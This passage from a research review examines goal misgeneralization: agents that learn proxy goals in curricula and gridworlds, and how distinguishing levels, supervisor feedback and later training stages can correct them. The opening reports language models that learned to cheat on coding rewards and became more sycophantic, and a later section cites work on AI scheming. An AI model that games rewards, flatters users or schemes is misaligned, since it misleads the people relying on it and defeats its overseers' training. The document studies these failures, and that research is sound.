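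Gaming can also spread to new tasks, as the A habit did. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on one kind of programming task also cheated on two other sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a model learned to exploit rewards for code. Its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, then rose from 36.2% to 58.7% without any reward for it. We therefore can't tell from transfer to new tasks whether a bad habit came from the questions or from the reward.

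### Training that selects among planted policies

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested their mixture model on language models, with a correct reward and a restricted set of questions. They first trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. The same questions appear under both labels. After this training, Gemma responded as each character about half the time, and its accuracy was 0.40 under either label.

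The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose to 0.63, and accuracy on the same questions with the B label fell to zero. The drop occurred because training had selected Alice, who refuses B-labelled questions, not because the model had forgotten the answers. Training on B-labelled questions selected Bob instead.

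Another experiment changed the questions in stages, so it resembles a curriculum more closely than the always-A experiment does. Each planted policy was to answer questions labelled with years up to a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026 and to refuse later ones. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. After training on 2025 questions it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after further training on 2026 questions it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 remained zero.

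None of the planted policies answered 2027 questions, so that last result largely follows from the design. Likewise, neither Alice nor Bob answers under both labels. The experiments show that correct rewards on some questions can make a model worse on others if it already contains policies that behave this way. They do not establish whether ordinary training produces such policies.

### Guidance that the trainer removes

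A trainer can also make early tasks easier by adding advice to the prompt, then remove the advice later. The reward and the tasks stay the same, but the advice may predict success so well that the agent comes to depend on it, like the agent that followed the bot from sphere to sphere.

*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advice to the agent's progress. The agent attempts each task eight times, and a second language model uses the successes and failures to edit a set of written tips. This model adds tips for types of task on which the agent rarely succeeds, revises them as the agent improves, and cuts them when the agent succeeds reliably. The aim is a success rate around one half, which gives GRPO the most contrast between attempts, without filtering tasks by success rate.

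Shi and colleagues tested agents with and without their tips in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For comparison, they included SkillRL, which builds a library of skills and normally keeps it after training. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Method and model size | With help | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| PATS, 1.5 billion parameters | 79.1% | 80.7% |
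| PATS, 7 billion | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| SkillRL, 1.5 billion | 71.9% | 47.4% |
| SkillRL, 7 billion | 91.4% | 84.8% |

Removing the tips barely affected the PATS agents, which also did better than agents trained by GRPO without tips (67.9% and 71.7%). The small SkillRL agent lost about 24 percentage points without its library. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the same agent did better without its library, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

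Adjusting the tips seems to matter. A version of PATS that could only add tips reached 72.9% in ALFWorld when tested without them. In a separate small experiment with fixed tips, an agent succeeded on 23% of tasks without the tips and 34% with them, so it still relied on them somewhat. *AutoScaffold* (2026), which also uses a second model to give temporary guidance, reports gains in four domains when the guidance is absent, but leaves open when such help improves what a model can do alone.

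An agent that does well without advice has learned to act without it, but we don't know how it would respond to wrong advice. As with the wrong-order bot, researchers could test this by giving a trained agent tips that conflict with the task and seeing whether it follows the tips or does the task.

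## How many training situations must separate the goal from the proxy

In the always-A experiment, choosing A earned the full reward on every biased question. Shuffling the options would have made A wrong about three times in four. Trainers often have to work between these extremes, because situations that separate the goal from the proxy can be rare or hard to produce. A theorem and several experiments, all with fixed training distributions, suggest roughly how many such situations are enough.

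### Levels that can penalize the proxy

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formally defines the term "distinguishing level". As before, J*(θ) is the highest expected return possible on level θ. K(π, θ) is the return that policy π would earn on that level if the proxy goal were the reward.

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes K on it also achieves J*(θ).
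- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximizes K on it earns less than J*(θ) − C.

The constant C sets how large a loss has to be to count. If C is 0, every level fits one of the two definitions. If C is 0.1, a maze in which the mouse loses something, but at most 0.05, by seeking the corner fits neither definition.

A maze can be non-distinguishing even if some policies that are optimal for the true goal are not optimal for the proxy. Suppose walls cut the mouse off from the cheese but not from the corner. Every policy then earns 0 reward for the true goal, so every policy is optimal for it and the maze is non-distinguishing. A mouse that runs to the corner gets the same reward as one that sits still, so training can't discourage running to the corner.

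Now suppose walls cut the mouse off from the corner but not from the cheese. No policy can reach the corner, so a policy that avoids the cheese does as well as any other on the proxy goal but loses reward. This makes the maze distinguishing. If we exchanged the goals in the definitions, the two mazes would swap classifications. The definitions treat the goals differently because they are meant to identify levels that can discourage the proxy, not the true goal.

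The maze with the unreachable corner also shows why the full term is "possibly" distinguishing. A mouse that goes to the cheese there does as well at reaching the corner as any other mouse, and it loses nothing. The definition requires only one bad policy, so such a level penalizes some ways of pursuing the proxy, but perhaps not the one the agent has learned.

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, where α is smaller than β and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when α is close to 0, and it does the most harm when β is close to 1. The trainer doesn't need to know what the proxy is or which levels expose it. But the reward must be correct on the distinguishing levels, and a designer may well have checked it less carefully for rare cases.

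### What approximate training allows

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and falls short of the best return there by more than βC.

The proof constructs such a policy:

1. On each C-distinguishing level, choose a policy that pursues the proxy optimally and loses more than C. By definition there is one. On every other level, choose any policy that pursues the proxy optimally.
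2. The agent observes which level it is in, so a single policy can combine all these choices.
3. In training, the combined policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels. On the others it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε, so training may stop there.
4. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels and nothing on the rest, which makes more than βC on average.

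In the corridor, an agent that always goes right loses 1 on each level with the goal on the left, so its average loss in training equals α. Over all 10,000 levels, α is 500/10,000, or 5%. If the trainer accepts any agent within 5% of a perfect score, this agent passes. If the goal is on the left half the time in deployment, β is 50% and the agent loses half the reward. The theorem's bound is only slightly lower, because C can be any number below 1.

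The theorem assumes a fixed training distribution, so for a curriculum we have to apply it to the current mix of levels. In the early stage, α is 0 and the agent that always goes right is acceptable even if ε is 0. In the final stage, α is 50% and only a very lax trainer would accept that agent.

Raising α above ε doesn't rule out every failure. Suppose 2% of the training corridors have the goal on the left and the trainer accepts a loss of 1%. An agent that always goes right now fails, because it loses 2%. But an agent that goes the wrong way in only half of the left-hand corridors loses 1% and passes. More generally, if an agent loses L on average on distinguishing levels and nothing elsewhere, its loss is αL in training and βL in deployment, as long as the distinguishing levels are of the same kind in both. Hence

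loss in deployment = (β / α) × loss in training

With β at 50%, the agent that passed with a loss of 1% loses 25% in deployment. A larger α reduces the harm that an acceptable policy can do, but no value of α suddenly makes that harm impossible.

The theorem also doesn't give the probability that training will find a bad policy, because it leaves out the learning algorithm's biases. An agent that finds coins easier to learn than directions might learn the true goal even when α is far below ε. Researchers have to train agents with different shares of distinguishing levels and test them to find out how many an agent needs in practice.

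### Moving some of the coins and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place. They measured how often each agent missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common, and larger shares reduced it further. They also recorded how often the agents died or got stuck on ordinary levels, to distinguish agents that lacked skill from agents that had learned the wrong goal.

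When 2% of levels had randomly placed coins, an agent that ignored the coin may have lost less than 2% of its reward, because an agent running to the right hits some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a script in *CoinRun* that only moved and jumped to the right, and it collected a randomly placed coin in 55.5% of levels. If random coins were about as easy to hit in the earlier experiment, an agent that ignored them would have lost less than 1% of its reward. The true threshold could be lower still, since the experiment included no share between 0 and 2%.

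In the maze, by contrast, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large, even when a large share of levels seemed to separate the goal from the proxy. The region sizes ran from 1 to 16, and performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved as the region grew. In a five-by-five region with every square open, the cheese would be exactly in the corner in only one maze out of 25, and the other 96% could penalize a mouse that went to the corner and stayed there.

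These figures make sense if the agent learned a different proxy. A mouse that goes to the top right part of the maze and then to any cheese nearby earns almost the full reward in all of these mazes, so its loss per level is close to zero. The network that Mini and colleagues examined behaved somewhat like this after training with a region of 25 squares. A level may separate the goal from some proxies and not others, so moving the cheese a few squares can rule out one proxy without ruling out a slightly broader one.

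### Three gridworlds with a controlled share

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provides the most systematic measurements. The researchers built three games on a 13-by-13 grid with random walls. For each game, they wrote one generator for mostly non-distinguishing levels and another for mostly distinguishing levels, and drew a share α of the training levels from the second. They tested α at 0%, at values from 0.001% to 10%, and at 100%. The table shows roughly how large α had to be before agents trained with domain randomization pursued the true goal on distinguishing levels.

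| Game | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

In the dish game, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can't get the cheese. In Keys and Chests, an agent that collects extra keys loses only time, and how much it loses depends on the layout, so the division between the two kinds of level is approximate.

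Training lasted 200 million steps in the cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. Below the thresholds, the agents still scored well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they earned little of the true reward and went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. Together, these results suggest goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of capability.

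The real shares were slightly lower than the nominal ones. For example, in about 7% of the mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, walls kept the mouse from reaching it, so those mazes did not separate the two goals.

Averages over test levels can also hide partial failures like the one in the corridor example. The researchers made 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese, and ran one saved agent from each training condition in all of them. Some agents did well with the cheese in most positions but badly in a few.

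### Why no single percentage carries over

In CoinRun, separating the goal from the proxy in 2% of training levels was enough to change behaviour greatly, while the corner game needed about 10%. The experiments differ in many ways, including their images, layouts and supply of levels, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

The dish game provides a more controlled comparison. The agent observed a stack of grids with a yes or no in each square. One grid marked the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, but six identical grids marked the dish. The researchers added the copies to make the dish easier to learn about than the cheese. With a single dish grid, agents trained by domain randomization were fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding more copies made them much more likely to go for the dish.

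The copies added no new information, and the levels and reward stayed the same. The number of distinguishing levels an agent needs therefore depends on how easily it can learn the proxy compared with the true goal. A trainer usually doesn't know this in advance, so a percentage from another environment is at best a starting point for a new test.

The amount of training matters too. The researchers extended domain randomization in the dish game from 200 million steps to 1,500 million, with three training runs per setting. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, the extra training helped less and less, and agents trained for 1,500 million steps were still less robust than those trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million. We would expect an improvement based on the theorem, because longer training should bring the policy closer to the optimum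 and so reduce ε.

If episodes of both kinds take about equally long, the number of steps an agent spends in distinguishing levels is roughly α times the length of training.

| Share α | Length of training | Steps in distinguishing levels | Result in the dish game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 2 million | Pursued the cheese |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 200,000 | Misgeneralized |
| 0.1% | 1,500 million | 1.5 million | Had gradually stopped misgeneralizing |

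At a share of 0.01%, even 1,500 million steps would include only about 150,000 in distinguishing levels. The results fit the idea that the agent needs a certain amount of practice on levels where the proxy fails. But the comparison covers very few settings in one game, and practice spread thinly among other levels may well have less effect than the same amount in one block.

### More levels of the same kind

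Adding variety to the training levels is a common remedy when an agent fails in new situations, but it works only if the new levels separate the goal from the proxy. The 100,000 CoinRun levels that Langosco and colleagues used in their original experiment taught the agent to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but none of them penalized it for ignoring the coin.

The gridworld experiments show the same thing with a nearly unlimited supply of levels. For every round of domain randomization, the generator produced new mazes, placing a wall in each free square with probability 25%. An agent would hardly ever have seen the same maze twice, but when the cheese was in the corner of every maze, the agents still learned to go to the corner.

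Adding levels can make the problem worse. If the trainer adds another 10,000 corridors with the goal on the right to the original 10,000, α falls from 5% to 2.5%. An agent that always goes right now scores 97.5% instead of 95%, although it is no better than before. Adding 10,000 corridors in the original proportions leaves α and the score unchanged but doubles the number of times that going right fails. That can help, as the longer training runs did. If the trainer already suspects that direction matters, the most efficient choice is to add corridors with the goal on the left.

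### One question to a supervisor

If α is 0, the theorem's condition holds even for perfect training, so the missing information must come from a source other than the rewards. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, an expert provided it by taking over when the agent asked for help. Other researchers have tried to correct the goal itself.

Armstrong and colleagues used a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) on the CoinRun problem. It has four steps:

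1. The agent trains with the coin at the right-hand end of every level, as in the original experiment.
2. It explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and stores the images from the first 50 steps of each.
3. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the training data. In this case, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
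4. A human supervisor sees an image that scores highly on each candidate and picks the one that shows the intended goal. The agent then trains for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The supervisor's answer is one bit of information. The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that got no answer and maximized the average of the two candidates. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 levels with random coins.

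| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves and jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, without the supervisor's answer | 65.42% |
| Agent with the supervisor's answer | 71.70% |

In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and jumped up and down against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned round and went back for the coin. This makes it more credible that the ACE agent had a different goal and wasn't just better at avoiding monsters.

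The ACE agent beat the script by 16.2 points and the standard agent beat it by 3.6, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as a more than fourfold improvement. The ACE agent scored 12.6 points higher than the standard agent, but still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They did not report the score of an agent trained on moved coins with the real reward, so we can't tell how many of these misses came from the wrong goal and how many from difficult levels. The standard agent also had no practice on levels with moved coins, which could explain a small part of the difference between the two agents.

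The ACE algorithm is proprietary, and the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it finds candidate goals, which is the hard part. If the true goal is not among the candidates, the supervisor can only choose the better of two wrong goals. The evidence so far comes from one game, CoinRun, where there were two obvious candidates and one of them was right.

ACE also needs levels with moved coins, though it needs no rewards on them. It therefore solves a milder problem than having no distinguishing levels at all. It addresses the case where the trainer can produce the separating situations but has no reward for them, which is plausible when scoring a situation is harder than creating it.

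### Feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) replaced the human supervisor with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. They trained a mouse for 50 million steps in mazes where the cheese was in a region around the top right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 10. They then gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a sample of the mouse's runs, and asked how the mouse might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's response included the possibility that the mouse could be confusing the cheese with its location. The responses also included other possible failures, such as irregular mazes and fake cheese, which the researchers did not pursue.

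Next they ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, and GPT-4 chose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. It slightly favored whichever run came second, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They used these answers to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good a move is. The mouse then trained in the original mazes for another 25 million steps, with this model providing its reward.

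For seven of the ten region sizes, the corrected mouse did better on fully random mazes than a mouse that kept the ordinary reward throughout. For the other three, they did equally well. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner.

The method failed at size 1 because the cheese was in the corner in every maze used for the mouse's final training. GPT-4's choices may have taught the reward model to reward reaching the cheese rather than the corner, but in those mazes a reward for reaching the cheese was also a reward for reaching the corner. At larger sizes, the cheese was elsewhere in some mazes, and the reward model could penalize a mouse that went to the corner instead. In the theorem's terms, the method increased the loss on distinguishing levels but did not change α. ACE avoided this problem by continuing its training on levels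 with moved coins.

GPT-4 was not a very reliable judge. When the researchers showed it 100 runs, half of them successful, it correctly judged whether the mouse had reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much worse at the task itself and solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer. The reward model's clear preferences nearly always matched GPT-4's, but it reproduced only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

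Nait El Barj and Sautory describe training one mouse with each method, so some of the differences between region sizes could be due to chance. A newer language model would probably judge the runs more accurately, but that alone would not help at size 1. To correct the mouse trained at that size, the researchers would have to use the learned reward in mazes where the cheese can be anywhere. They had already built such mazes to collect GPT-4's preferences.

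## Whether later training stages remove an early proxy

A common defence of curricula is that the final stage is the real task, so it will correct whatever the agent learned wrongly before, including a proxy goal. Consistent with this view, *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the aim of a curriculum as a final policy that performs well on the target distribution.

### What the final stage has to provide

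Later training can remove the proxy only if the final stage includes enough levels where pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. The number needed depends on how easily the agent learns the proxy. If there are no such levels, even a better reward doesn't help, as Nait El Barj and Sautory found when they kept the cheese in the corner.

The final stage must also last long enough, and the agent must still explore. These two conditions are connected. Suppose that when the goal is at the left end of the corridor, the agent goes right with probability

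p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Gradient ascent on the expected reward lowers z at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). If p is close to 1, the agent almost never goes left, so it almost never finds out that going left is rewarded, and z hardly changes. The amount of practice needed to bring p down to 50% is proportional to 2z + exp(z) − exp(−z), where z is the value at the start of that practice.

| Probability of going right at the start of the final stage | Relative amount of practice needed |
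|---|---|
| 90% | 13 |
| 99% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 1,013 |

An early stage that makes the agent more consistent therefore makes the proxy much harder to remove in the final stage. The trainer can't choose a sensible length for the final stage without knowing how consistently the agent pursues the proxy. Many algorithms counter this consistency by adding a small bonus for random behaviour.

### Mazes with a different goal in each stage

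Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* provides the most detailed evidence on what agents retain when training moves to a new stage. Their agents trained in random 8-by-8 mazes, each with a goal object of a particular colour and shape. An agent saw an image of the maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and -0.1 for every other step. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

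Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal with PPO. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy in a second stage on a different one of the eight red or black goals, producing 96 two-stage agents. They left blue out of the second stage because red and blue each occupy one channel of the image, so the results should be symmetrical.

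The tests added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs, and gave each agent 100 episodes with each pair. The object scores, which work like chess ratings, were computed from three-quarters of an agent's pairs. They correctly predicted its preference in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure also covers agents from a later part of the study, but it supports treating the scores as a fair summary of what an agent pursues. The value of a feature, such as red, is the average score of the objects that have it.

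Preferences from the first stage survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross pursued crosses but kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. To check this across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared training sequences that were identical except for one feature of the first goal. A feature that appeared only in the first goal ended up with a much higher value than in agents that never trained on it.

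The results were different when the two goals shared a feature. Training on a red diamond and then on a red cross strengthened the preference for red, but the agent came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Going to red things already earned the reward, so the agent had little need to learn about the new shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

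Blocking training into stages makes their order matter when the goals share a feature. In that case, agents often valued crosses much less if training on the cross came second. Reversing the stages had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

Rewards often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some sequences they did not drop, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal. A trainer who watched only the reward would have seen a successful second stage and no sign of the old preferences.

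### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them:

1. Each object has a value v = φ · Sw. The vector φ marks the object's colour and shape. The matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.
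2. The values determine the choices. In a maze with objects a and b, the probability of reaching a first is exp(v_a) / (1 + exp(v_a) + exp(v_b)), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. For each stage, the method takes 100 small steps that change w to make reaching the goal more probable, with a bonus of size τ for randomness. The next stage starts from the resulting w.
4. The method compares the predicted choices with the real ones and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the difference.

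The last step has 57 adjustable parameters, whose values are the same for every agent, so any difference between the predictions for two agents comes only from their training histories.

If the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated training changes w only in the direction of the goal's own features, and it stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was about 0.7, so this limit is about 1.4. A simplified version, in which all features are equally easy to learn, don't affect each other and start at 0, gives these values:

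| Training sequence | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the red cross starts the second stage with a value of 0.7 because it is red. Only 0.7 remains to be learned, and red and cross share it equally. Even this simple version reproduces how old values persist, shared features strengthen, new features are blocked, and order affects the result.

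In the fitted version, the feature strengths are about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze walls. This ordering fits the behaviour of agents trained on a single goal. An agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses over red, while one trained on a red diamond favoured red over diamonds.

The next table shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted and real choices in three tests on agents the method had not been fitted to. The divergence is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as predictions get worse. One alternative method ignores the order of the stages, and another ignores every stage except the last.

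| Model | Held-out training sequences | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The predictions were clearly worse when the model was given only the last stage, so earlier training mattered. Including the order of the stages helped much less, and on held-out sequences the first two models differed by less than the standard error of about 0.003. Order does affect goals that share a feature, but it explains little of the overall variation between agents.

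The method also leaves much unexplained. Its error was 0.151 when it was fitted to all the data, and 0.092 when scores were fitted separately to each agent's choices.

### Old preferences that cost nothing

These experiments don't show that a final stage can't remove an early proxy. In the sequences without distractors, each training maze contained only one object, so the agent never had to choose between objects. An agent that liked blue things and diamonds as well as red crosses therefore received the same reward in the second stage as one that liked only red crosses, and none of the second-stage mazes was a distinguishing level for the old preference.

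In the simplified model, the value of diamond likewise stays at 0.7 because training on the red cross never changes it. The persistence therefore shows that a preference can survive later training when it doesn't reduce the agent's reward, but not what happens when it does, as with "always go right" in the final stage of the corridor. The true goal also usually changed between the stages, whereas a strict curriculum keeps it the same.

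Brown and Young did train other agents with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. Going to the distractor first costs an agent 0.1 for each extra step, so a distractor that resembled the old goal would penalize the old preference. In their model, adding a distractor makes the change in w proportional to

g · [(1 − g) · (goal features) − d · (distractor features)]

where g is the probability of reaching the goal first and d the probability of reaching the distractor first. (The full formula has another factor, from the bonus for randomness.) Training now lowers the value of the distractor's features, and the effect is stronger if the agent often goes to the distractor. But g multiplies the whole expression, so an agent that never reaches the goal gets no correction. The corridor agent that never goes left has the same problem.

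Settings fitted to agents trained without distractors predicted the agents trained with distractors about as well as the method predicted other unseen agents, which gives the formula some support. But the analysis of persistence and order covers only the agents trained without distractors, and Brown and Young give no separate result for sequences in which the old goal returns as a distractor. The most useful next experiment would test those sequences. One group of agents could train on a blue diamond and then on red crosses with blue diamonds nearby, and another on the same goals with an unrelated distractor.

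The always-A experiment comes closer to a real correction, because shuffling the answers meant that models that kept choosing A were often wrong. Some of the language models recovered almost completely, and others only partly.

### Features that survive a change of data

Neural networks often forget earlier tasks when they train on new ones, which suggests that a long final stage should erase an early proxy. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence against relying on this. They trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through the data. For the first 1,000, they altered the data in one of three ways:

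- The network began with a small part of the data, and the rest arrived gradually.
- The labels began wrong, and the researchers gradually corrected them.
- The labels began wrong and changed at random on every pass, with fewer wrong ones each time.

All the networks then trained for 1,500 passes on the complete, correct data. Their accuracy on the training images was almost the same as if they had trained on that data from the start, but accuracy on new images was considerably lower and had stopped improving. The version with a growing dataset is the most like a curriculum because its data never contained errors.

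Igl and colleagues suggest that a network reuses old features if they still work reasonably well, and otherwise learns new ones. To test this, they varied how useful the early features were for the final task. Features that supported an accuracy of only about 30% did little lasting harm. Features that supported about 60% did the most harm. They were good enough to keep but worse than what the network could have learned from scratch.

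By analogy, a proxy goal that still yields a fair amount of reward in the final stage may be harder to remove than one that yields none. However, the experiment measured accuracy on images, not which goal an agent pursued.

Their remedy is to periodically train a fresh network to imitate the current one on the current data, then continue with the fresh network. In the image experiment, a fresh network that learned only from the old network's answers recovered the lost accuracy. The method also improved reinforcement learning agents' performance on new Procgen levels. It can't remove a proxy by itself, since the fresh network also copies proxy-seeking behaviour, but it might discard old features that a corrected agent no longer needs.

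Studies of image classifiers trained on one dataset and then another have reached different conclusions about whether biases from the first persist. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that changing the second dataset could overcome these biases, often without much loss of performance. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases planted in the first dataset sometimes survived even though the researchers had explicitly removed them from the second.

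A reinforcement learning agent may well be harder to correct than a classifier. A classifier is given the correct label for every training image, whatever it predicted, while an agent has to try the right action before it can receive the reward.

### Whether the path of training matters

These results bear on a more general disagreement about whether the path training takes affects the agent it produces. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AI systems might fake good behaviour to gain power, reviews both sides.

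One view is that the intermediate steps of training don't affect the final result. It draws on Mingard and colleagues (2020), who suggest that ordinary training behaves roughly as if it drew networks at random from the distribution used to set the initial weights until it found one with the observed training performance. A related argument is that training can usually find a route from a worse solution to a better one because networks have so many parameters.

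On the opposing view, training resembles evolution, which has to build on what already exists and so may never reach some designs, such as wheels. Training also changes a network step by step, so the solutions the network can reach may depend on what it learned first. Carlsmith points out that curricula could provide evidence for this, if task order affects final performance and not only learning speed. He guesses that the path training takes matters, but he doesn't try to settle the question.

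He also warns against treating every difference between training runs as evidence. If two runs with different random seeds produce different agents, then the starting weights or chance affected the result. Random drawing would also produce such differences.

Brown and Young's results count against the idea that only the last stage matters, because agents with the same final goal had different preferences. The results are weaker evidence that order matters, since the model that ignored order did nearly as well. Brown and Young acknowledge that much longer training might reduce the influence of early goals.

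The two sides disagree less than they might seem to about a final stage with many distinguishing levels. If training gets close to the optimum in that stage, the agent must behave well on those levels, whatever its earlier training. The earlier training could still affect what the agent does in situations that the final stage doesn't cover. For example, some of the language models trained on shuffled maths questions kept choosing A in other subjects.

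### Curricula that end on the target distribution

Self-paced methods try to guarantee that the final stage really is the intended task. *Self-Paced Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced an early version, with a series of training distributions that balance high reward against progress towards the target. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to neural networks. If P is the training distribution and T the target, their method seeks a high value of

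(average return under P) − α · D(P ‖ T)

where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The method alternates between training the agent on levels from P and adjusting P, with a limit on how far P can move at a time. At first α is 0, so P favours levels on which the agent already does well. Later, the method sets α so that the penalty is a fixed proportion of the average return. As P approaches T, α grows and pulls P the rest of the way.

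Klink and colleagues want the distributions to match at the end so that the final policy is a local maximum on the target task, meaning no small change would improve it. A much better policy could still exist. In practice, training can stall before reaching even a local maximum, as with the corridor agent that goes right 99.9% of the time.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee that P includes the distinguishing levels. Suppose the goal is on the left in 1% of the target corridors and in none of the training corridors. D(P ‖ T) is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the curriculum seems almost finished even though it contains no level that could correct the agent. The reverse divergence, D(T ‖ P), would be infinite. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Sahraei Ardakani and Song, 2026) uses this reverse form. In practice, both methods use normal distributions, which give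 every level some probability but can make it extremely small.

Sahraei Ardakani and Song also set a minimum average return. When the agent falls below it, the curriculum shifts towards levels with higher returns. Otherwise it moves towards the target distribution as far as the minimum allows. They show that the training distribution approaches the target in the long run, unless the agent can't maintain the minimum return. A real run may end before the distributions match, or soon afterwards, which would leave little time to correct an early proxy.

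An agent with a proxy goal could also keep the curriculum from reaching its target. Suppose we apply the same rule to the corridor, with a minimum return of 95% and a target in which the goal is on the left in half the levels. An agent that always goes right meets the minimum only while at most 5% of the levels have the goal on the left, so the curriculum stops there. The agent might still learn from those levels, but it gets a tenth as many of them as it would by training on the target directly. This gives a reason to doubt Sahraei Ardakani and Song's argument that their method does no worse than training on the target from the start, even when it fails to converge. Lowering the minimum to 60% would let the share of levels with the goal on the left rise to 40%, which would make the proxy easier to correct.

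## How adaptive curricula select for or against separating situations

Later training can correct a proxy goal only on levels that penalize it, and in an adaptive curriculum the agent's behaviour affects whether it gets such levels. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes the learner and the curriculum as coupled, because the curriculum determines the agent's experience and the agent's behaviour supplies the information for the next curriculum. Whether training corrects the proxy therefore depends largely on how the teacher's selection rule handles levels on which an agent following the proxy fails.

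### Four selection rules in the corridor

The comparison below is a calculation, not an experiment. Take the corridor in which the agent can see the goal, and ignore discounting. Let p be the agent's success rate on one level with the goal on the left. A teacher could score this level in four ways:

- True regret is the best possible return minus the agent's average return, which is 1 − p here.
- Estimated regret replaces the best possible return with the best return the agent has ever had on that level.
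- Learnability is p(1 − p). Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, justify it as the chance of a successful experience multiplied by the room for improvement.
- A success filter tries the level several times and drops it if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With eight attempts, it keeps the level with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate on the level | True regret | Estimated regret | Learnability | Chance of passing the filter |
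|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, goal never reached | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0% now, goal reached in the past | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
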